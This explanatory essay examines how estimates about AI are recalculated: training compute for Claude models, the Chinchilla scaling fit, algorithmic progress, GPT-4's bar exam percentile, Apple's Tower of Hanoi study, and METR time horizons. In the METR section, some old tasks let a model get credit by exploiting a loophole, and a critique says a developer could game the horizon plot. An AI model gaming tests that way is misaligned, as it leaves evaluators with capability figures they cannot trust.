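Epoch AI's entry for Opus 4 implies two very different levels of uncertainty. It states that Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a fourfold range. But it also labels the estimate "speculative", which implies a factor of 31 either way, or about 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A true value of 4 × 10^25 would fall outside the first range but well inside the second. The second range is so wide that Anthropic could hardly have disclosed anything that would refute it.

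Estimates from cost are loose for a different reason. They depend on assumptions about price, number format and utilisation, as well as on the amount spent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI starts from Anthropic's remark that training the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and gets a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. If Anthropic spent $40 million at $4 per H100-hour and reached 30% of the BF16 peak, it got about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it spent $80 million at $2 an hour and reached 50% of the FP8 peak, it got about 1.4 × 10^26. The higher spending accounts for only a factor of 2 in that difference, and the other assumptions account for the rest.

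Another way to estimate a model's training compute is from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI uses models with known training compute to fit a curve relating score to compute for each benchmark, then finds how much compute would explain another model's scores. To test the method, it removed models from the data one at a time or in families and estimated their compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2. Five of the seven examples it lists are overestimates, the largest by a factor of 4.6.

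This method tends to overestimate the compute behind new models. If a developer gets better results from the same compute, the curve gives a higher estimate even though the compute hasn't changed. Epoch AI therefore limited its comparison set to fairly efficient models and declined to estimate the later Gemini 2.0 Pro this way, because the result would probably be too high. It also advises against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, since that would be circular.

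Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of AI companies' compute, revised his figures within a day of Kaplan's statement. He did so in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, where backslashN (2026) worried about what the disclosure meant for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4.x models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now thinks the figure could be about a quarter of that.

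His reasoning can be checked from the numbers he gives. He assumes that developers choose a certain number of tokens per parameter, so the first formula becomes

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens per parameter) × (active parameters)^2.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
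| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute from the formula | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The smaller model and the lower ratio of tokens to parameters each roughly halve the estimate. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's prices, by estimating how large a model it could run at those prices and still make its usual margin. That estimate also depends on how efficiently the chips run when serving customers, and he lowered his assumption from 60–70% to perhaps 40%.

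Kaplan's statement gave Nesov one upper limit, and he changed five assumptions to fit it. Other combinations of changes would fit equally well. Unlike the XSL critics, who had a published derivation to check, Nesov can tell only that at least one of his assumptions was probably wrong.

Nesov also cautioned that the statement covers "most" Claude models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. A separate comment on *My picture of the present in AI* gives an estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos. It assumes three months of FP8 training at 40% utilisation at a site with 300 megawatts of power, enough for about 200,000 H100s. Kaplan's statement neither supports nor excludes the estimate.

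Outsiders cannot check the statement either, and Anthropic has a stake in it. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that since June 2026 the company has urged lawmakers to lower the compute threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. Leading models that fall below 10^26 are a good argument for this change. Kaplan is in a position to know, and Anthropic's stake is no reason to disbelieve the statement, but it does make the figure for each model worth having.

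Forecasts depend on these estimates too. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The median projection assumed that the compute of the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models will not be among the 30, though other companies' models may still bring the total to 30.

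### The Chinchilla replication

The nearest parallel to the XSL recount concerns a formula for balancing a model's size against the amount of data it is trained on. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used more than 400 training runs to find the best balance, then tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with about the same compute.

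They estimated the balance in three ways. The first two compared training runs directly, and both implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate as compute increases. The third fitted a formula to all the runs at once:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, at rates that depend on α and β.

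Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the third method. Hoffmann and colleagues had published a chart showing their runs as coloured points but had not released the data, so Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed most of it from the chart. The published formula did not fit the reconstructed points and was also inconsistent with the first two methods.

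The published error bars were also so narrow that, by the replicators' calculation, Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed over 600,000 training runs to justify them. They had probably made fewer than 500. Error bars usually shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so these were about 35 times too narrow. Murphy and Robshaw had found a similar warning sign in XSL when they counted more independent equations than terms. In both cases, readers could detect a problem from the published numbers before anyone knew its cause.

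There were two causes. The program that searched for the best values of *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β had stopped too early because the quantity it was minimising was poorly scaled. Hoffmann and colleagues had also rounded the values printed in the paper enough to bias its predictions noticeably. The paper's source file contained more precise values.

The effect of each mistake shows up when one uses the formula to choose a model. Minimising *L* while keeping 6*ND* equal to the compute *C* gives

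*N* = (α*A* / β*B*)^(1/(α+β)) × (*C*/6)^(β/(α+β)).

For 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount used for Gopher, the three sets of values lead to quite different models:

| Values used | α | β | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed in the paper | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Source file, less rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
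| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The refitted values come very close to the ratio used to train Chinchilla, 20 tokens per parameter. The replication therefore overturned one of the paper's calculations but strengthened its main conclusion. By contrast, once the XSL recount showed that Courtois and Pieprzyk's count of equations was wrong, nothing else supported their estimate.

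The original researchers also reacted differently. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the 2022 paper, publicly acknowledged the error soon after the replication appeared. The team had little to lose by admitting it, since their recommendation survived. His acknowledgment settled the question within weeks, when outsiders could otherwise have pursued it only with reconstructed data.

Later work mostly supports the recommendation but makes the methods look more fragile. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the guidance robust to various changes in the analysis. Czech and colleagues (2026), cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of scaling-law estimates, reported systematic biases in the second of the three original methods. Agreement with that method is therefore weaker evidence for the refitted formula than it seemed in 2024.

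Such problems are common in the field. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that many omit details needed to replicate them, and that reasonable choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. Even the definition of a model's size can change the result. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues recommended much larger models than Chinchilla's balance does. Pearce and Song traced much of the gap to the 2020 paper's parameter count, which left out the parameters in the lookup tables, the same ones that distort the short formula for the original transformer.

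### How much compute a fixed capability needs

Training compute is the compute one developer used to train one model. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability is a closer counterpart of a work factor, and it falls as researchers find better methods. If one developer needed 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score and another later needed only 10^23, algorithmic progress between the two was tenfold.

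Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. They used a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data become more effective every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Compute efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a corresponding interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

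Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the innovations behind this gain. They took the total gain from 2012 to 2023 to be 22,000-fold. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and found that these accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other papers that the remaining innovations added less than another factor of 10. Together these explain less than a factor of 100, leaving a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

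They found most of it by changing the scale of the comparison. The transformer had replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of compute. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss, the part above *E*, falls as *C*^(−*a*) with the old design and as *C*^(−*b*) with the new one. To match a new model trained with *C* FLOP, the old design then needs an amount proportional to *C*^(*b*/*a*), so the gain in efficiency is proportional to

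*C*^(*b*/*a* − 1).

If, hypothetically, *b* were 20% larger than *a*, the gain would be ten times as large at 10^25 FLOP as at 10^20. When they accounted for scale, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the move to transformers. Progress has been far slower for people who train small models.

Ho then worked with different colleagues on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which measures capability by test results instead of loss. No single benchmark is useful for long, because scores go from near zero to near perfect as models improve. Ho's team built a statistical model that places many benchmarks and AI systems on one scale, including systems that were never tested on the same benchmarks. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which they describe as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

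| Estimate | Measure of capability | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss | About 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Loss | Less than 1.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | Loss | About 2.2-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmarks | About 6-fold |

(The yearly rates for Gundlach and colleagues spread their totals evenly over eleven years.) Over three years, a gain of 2.8-fold a year compounds to 22-fold, and a gain of 6-fold a year to 216-fold.

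Part of the disagreement comes from whether capability is measured by loss or by benchmark scores. Developers usually measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can greatly improve the model's problem solving. According to the charts that 机器之心 describes, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index.

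Pretraining loss and the index can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the index, against 149 for o3. The relation between the two measures also changes over time. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since the start of the year than before, but that the index had not accelerated similarly.

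The scale of the comparison matters just as much, as Gundlach and colleagues' two rows show within a single study. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) adds that the result depends on how often one measures. Comparing today's methods with those of ten years ago at today's scale credits the new methods with an advantage they did not have when people first adopted them. Comparing methods every few months, as Davidson guesses AI companies do, makes this effect much smaller. He asks the companies to publish the data that would show which comparison is right.

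Errors in public compute estimates also affect these rates. If outsiders believe that a new model used four times as much compute as it did, they will overestimate the compute needed to reach its capability and so underestimate algorithmic progress. Leaving out models whose compute outsiders have to estimate avoids this error but removes many of the most capable systems from the data.

The compute needed for an AI capability depends on the best training method anyone has found, whereas the work factor of XSL is fixed because it belongs to one published algorithm. Developers keep many of their training methods secret, so an estimate from public models is closer to an upper limit, just as the best known attack on a cipher puts an upper limit on the cipher's strength.

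The choice of rate matters for laws with fixed compute thresholds. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 after about 27 months at the 2024 rate, or about 15 months at sixfold a year. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, it would take at least five and a half years.

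## Re-estimating how hard a task is

Unlike compute, which is measured in FLOP, task difficulty has no standard unit. Researchers usually measure it against people, by asking how many candidates score lower on the same exam or how long skilled workers need for the same job. Where they lack such data, they ask an expert to judge. They seldom derive difficulty from the structure of the task, the way cryptographers derive a work factor from a count of equations and terms. Anyone re-analysing a difficulty estimate therefore has to examine the choice of people and tasks as well as the arithmetic.

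### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published when OpenAI released the model in March 2023, listed a score of 298 out of 400 for GPT-4 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile of candidates, compared with about the 10th for the previous model, GPT-3.5, which had scored 213.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI's report gave sources for other exams but none for the 90th percentile on the bar exam. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The figure may have come from a footnote by the researchers who ran the test. They had used a percentile chart from a recent sitting, and the best-known such charts came from Illinois, which had a similar exam of its own until 2019. The exam is held in February and July, and in the Illinois chart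 for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. On the charts, the median score was about 264 points in February and about 282 in July, so the February chart compares GPT-4 with an unusually weak group.

Martínez recalculated the percentile for other groups. The July chart puts 298 points at about the 68th percentile. No chart exists for people taking the exam for the first time, so he assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Official data give them an average of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the essay half to match, so he took the average total to be 287.6. He then worked out the spread of the scores from the pass mark and the pass rate in New York:

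standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / *z*,

where *z* is the point on the standard bell curve below which the observed share of candidates falls. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score is 10.4 points above the average, or 0.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 62nd percentile.

For a comparison with people who qualify as lawyers, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That is about 31% of first-time candidates. The share of the remaining candidates who scored below GPT-4 is

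(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(Martínez's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam in the last row. In his detailed table, 48th belongs to a score of 300.)

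GPT-4's score is 298 in every row, but changing the comparison group alone moves it from the top tenth to slightly below the middle. The arithmetic is correct in every row. Most readers wanted to know how GPT-4 compared with lawyers, which the February figure does not show. The cryptographers who argued over XSL had agreed in advance that an attack must beat exhaustive search, but nobody had agreed on a comparison group for GPT-4. Martínez could still refute OpenAI's description of its percentiles as conservative.

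He also re-measured the score, and over 50 trials GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, almost identical to the original researchers' 75.7%. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply told to answer the question and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. Among candidates who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on this half of the exam.

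Martínez could not confirm the essay score. The original graders were lawyers on the research team who had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners, and they knew at first which answers were GPT-4's. If they were too generous by 9 points, the essays would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates. GPT-4 would still have passed, because its total was 28 points above the usual pass mark. The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

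### Apple's puzzles

A puzzle of adjustable size seems to offer something closer to a work factor, because the length of its shortest solution is mathematically fixed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) used four such puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The team worked at Apple, and newspapers around the world covered the result.

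The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and *N* disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player has to move the other *N* − 1 disks to the spare peg, and must later move them all again to put them on top of it. The minimum number of moves *M* therefore satisfies

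*M*(*N*) = 2 × *M*(*N* − 1) + 1,

and since one disk takes one move, *M*(*N*) = 2^*N* − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues asked for the complete list of moves, sampled 25 answers for each puzzle size, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although the token limit allowed more. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

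Two objections could be checked on paper. The first concerns the length of the answer. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, counted about 10 tokens per move, so a full list takes about

10 × (2^*N* − 1)

tokens. That is 40,950 tokens for 12 disks and 81,910 for 13. With a limit of 64,000, no model could write out the full solution for 13 disks or more, however well it reasoned.

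The other objection concerns a puzzle in which *N* actors and their *N* agents must cross a river in a boat that holds *k* people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Mathematicians had already shown that the puzzle has a solution only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues had tested models on six or more pairs with that boat, and had marked them as failing when they did not solve these impossible puzzles.

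In a revised version of the paper, the Apple team removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. They described the crossings as less suitable for testing planning, but not as impossible. They also defended their main finding with evidence unaffected by these objections. With eight disks, the first wrong move was typically around move 40 of 255, long before any limit on length. Most models already failed river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 moves.

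### A flawed comment with a correct proof

Lawsen's comment also had serious flaws. He wrote it with the AI model Claude Opus, and The Decoder reported that he later called it a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025) reproduces a passage in *Bluesky Thread* in which Lawsen explains that he meant the comment as obvious satire and realised too late that readers could not tell it from a serious submission.

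The worst error was in the token count. The first version wrongly assumed that a model must repeat all earlier moves at every step, which would take about 5 × (2^*N*)^2 tokens. This reaches the output limit of 64,000 tokens between six and seven disks, close to where the models began to fail, so the limit seemed to explain the whole collapse. After readers pointed out the error, Lawsen corrected the formula and acknowledged that most models fail well before the limit. He then suggested that they choose to stop early, and quoted an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". One such output cannot explain answers that go wrong at move 40.

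Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise. The test shows that the models knew the method, which Shojaee and colleagues had not denied. They had claimed that models cannot reliably carry it out.

None of this weakens the proof that six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, which holds regardless of who cites it or why. Similarly, Murphy and Robshaw's misprinted totals did not affect their argument against XSL.

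### Running the puzzles again

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. To keep answers short, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position just reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving back and forth endlessly. The limit on output length was therefore not the only cause of failure.

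The result reversed on river crossings. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

Even puzzles with many pairs are easy when the boat holds four. One pair can take another across, return without it, and repeat until everyone has crossed. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so no rule is broken. For 100 pairs this takes 99 crossings one way and 98 back, or 197 in all, but the solver only has to find the method once. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are very few valid sequences, and the solver has to find one of them. The number of pairs and the number of moves are therefore poor measures of difficulty.

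Even the sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is open to more than one reading. Suppose that a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.5%, whatever the size of the puzzle, and cannot recover from a mistake. Its chance of completing the puzzle is then 0.995 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
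| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

A small, constant error rate per move can make accuracy collapse as disks are added to the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. But a constant error rate does not explain everything Shojaee and colleagues saw. One model made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle but failed before move 50 with twelve disks. They also found that removing the randomness from one model's choice of words did not prevent the collapse. Whether such failures show a lack of reasoning or only unreliable execution remains unsettled, partly because the two sides never agreed on a test that would distinguish the two explanations.

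Later experiments mostly confirm that the failures are real and that their extent depends on the set-up. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models wrote out whole solutions without being cut off, which is further evidence against the output limit as the main cause. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still reports a sharp collapse as disks are added, in newer models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. But *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) introduced a system that divides the work into small steps, and it completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. An AI system that can run code can solve the puzzle easily, since the models Lawsen tested in 2025 could already write the program.

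### How METR calculates a time horizon

The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model works, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task under timed conditions. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two attempts of one hour and four hours is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. If nobody has completed a task, an expert estimates the time. Most tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program scores the result. Each model attempts every task several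 times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how fast success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives *p* = 1/2 whatever the slope. For a model with a horizon of two hours, two different slopes would give these chances:

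| Human time for the task | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |

The 80% time horizon, which METR also publishes, is 30 minutes with the steeper slope and 7.5 minutes with the shallower one. Two models with the same 50% time horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than the time people need must explain the difference.

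### What moved the figures in 2026

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of individual runs, so outsiders can repeat the fit. It has also revised the figures itself. For METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or let a model get credit by exploiting a loophole. METR then measured 14 models again:

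| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this made little difference. It attributes the faster trend mainly to new tasks that probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the revised data, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and suggested that the choice of tasks might be responsible.

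In March METR corrected a mistake in the fit. Its program had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The discovery prompted a wider check in which METR (2026) varied other parts of the analysis, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
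|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | About 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 h 11 min |
| Noise correction, public tasks left out | 5 h 20 min |

(METR gives the figure for a shared slope only after the noise correction, as 7 h 51 min, a reduction of 6%. The table reverses that reduction.)

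In the second row, the horizon became shorter even though METR improved the model's results. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. Under the standard curve, such failures are almost impossible unless the slope is shallow, so a few of them flatten the whole curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks. There were no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve. Without the easy failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

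Using one slope for all models makes each model's curve less sensitive to its own odd failures. When METR tested how well different curves predicted results on held-out groups of tasks, the shared slope did best. This is a good reason to prefer the shared slope and to think 12 hours is probably too high, even before any correction to the human times.

The drop from leaving out public tasks comes almost entirely from five machine-learning research tasks that METR took from a benchmark called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 solved four of them far more often than Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The scores appear genuine, so the drop shows how much a handful of long tasks can affect the horizon estimate. *How to game the METR plot*, an outside critique, makes the same point about earlier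 results and adds that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by doing well on a few long tasks.

### The noise in human times

METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that should take people eight hours or more. Experts estimated the rest. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4.

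When many task estimates have random errors this large, the tasks with the longest estimates are likely to rank that high partly because someone overestimated them. A model that solves them then gets credit for longer tasks than it actually completed.

METR could not remove the noise in the human times, so it estimated the effect by adding more. It made the times noisier in simulated copies of the data, measured how the horizon grew with each increase, and extended the trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 this gave the 7 h 38 min in the table. The method is rough, and METR warns that the true reduction for the leading models could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. Nobody can recompute the human times from METR's published data, and because most of the tasks are private, outsiders cannot hire their own professionals to time them all.

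Outside re-analyses identify similar weak points. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares ways of drawing the success curves from METR's data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to a collection of mathematical programming problems. Two different curves produced closely matching rankings of models and horizons of similar size, but the horizons still depended on the choice of human times, the type of problem and the mix of attempts. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses METR's repeated runs to study how the risk of failure changes during a task. It lists five possible sources of bias, including errors in human times, the removal of tasks because of their results, and the mix of tasks.

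These corrections affect the estimate for a single model more than the trend. Lowering an estimate from 11 h 59 min to 5 h 20 min reduces it by a factor of about 2.2, or slightly more than one doubling. With a doubling time of 131 days, the trend would reach the larger figure about five months after the smaller one. If the same correction applied to every model, the doubling time would not change. But METR found that noise in human times had little effect on models before Opus 4.5, so part of the recent acceleration could be a measurement artefact.

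METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of 2 in each direction, allow for a different choice of tasks, and most of the alternative analyses give estimates within them. XSL's critics could tolerate far larger uncertainties because the attack missed the threshold for a break by so much. A time horizon has no such threshold, so a re-analysis can make it more accurate but cannot refute it in the same way.

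### Beyond the longest tasks

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few long tasks. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

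The update also includes open-ended work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Difficulty here depends on experts' judgement of both how long the work would take a person and whether the model has done it.

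In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Estimates based on METR's were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. No choice of curve or correction for noise comes close to explaining the gap. But the companies' figures describe their own research work, while METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The comparison is a strong argument against reading a one-week horizon as the ability to do any week of a researcher's job, but it does not show that METR miscalculated the horizon on its own tasks.

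### When the answer key is wrong

An AI system's score also depends on the reference answers used to grade it, which usually come from people. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded models' answers to physics benchmarks. They found broken evaluations, and also found that scores on leading benchmarks were already close to the maximum.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. None of the problems had been published, so the models could not have seen the solutions. The models could use the tools a physicist would normally have, and a program graded only their final answers, by comparing them with the problem writers' answers. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, for an average of less than $3 each.

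The program had at first marked several correct answers as wrong. The researchers examined the disagreements and found errors in the human solutions. In a benchmark of 50 problems, each such error lowers a model's score by two percentage points, so a few can hide most of the difference between a very good score and a nearly perfect one. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent mistakes will be errors in the answer key.

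Physicists could settle these disagreements between the model and the person who wrote the problem without appealing to an authority, because each problem has a definite answer that anyone with the training can derive again. This is the closest any of these evaluations comes to the XSL recount, although the researchers re-derived the answers rather than the difficulty. Their estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less is still a judgement.

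Reviewing only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. A fair check would also include some of the answers marked right, in case a model and a human made the same mistake. Matching errors should be rare when the answers are long formulas or precise numbers, unless both used the same faulty method.

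## Repeat tests that measured something different

A lower score on a repeat test may mean that the original figure was wrong or that the second test measured something else. A repeat test refutes a capability claim only if it tests the same system under the same conditions. The XSL critics faced a mild form of this problem because the attack had two versions, and each needed its own refutation. Both versions were published, so a critic could state exactly which one a result covered. AI companies, by contrast, often announce scores for models they never release, obtained with settings they don't publish.

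### o3 and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a private benchmark of advanced problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Three Fields Medal winners considered the hardest problems exceptionally difficult and expected AI to need several years to solve them, according to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled its reasoning model o3 and announced a score of 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Earlier models had solved about 2% of the problems.

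OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI tested the released model and published its results on 18 April (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model scored about 10%. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen 2025) compares the two scores in its headline, but the tests may have differed in four ways.

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
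| Model | Pre-release o3 | Released o3 |
| Compute per question | High, exact amount unpublished | That of the released model |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's own |
| Problems | Probably 180 | 290 |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

A scaffold is the software that runs a model during a test, for example by letting it execute code or try again after a mistake. Epoch AI itself suggested the scaffold, the compute and the problem set as possible causes of the gap.

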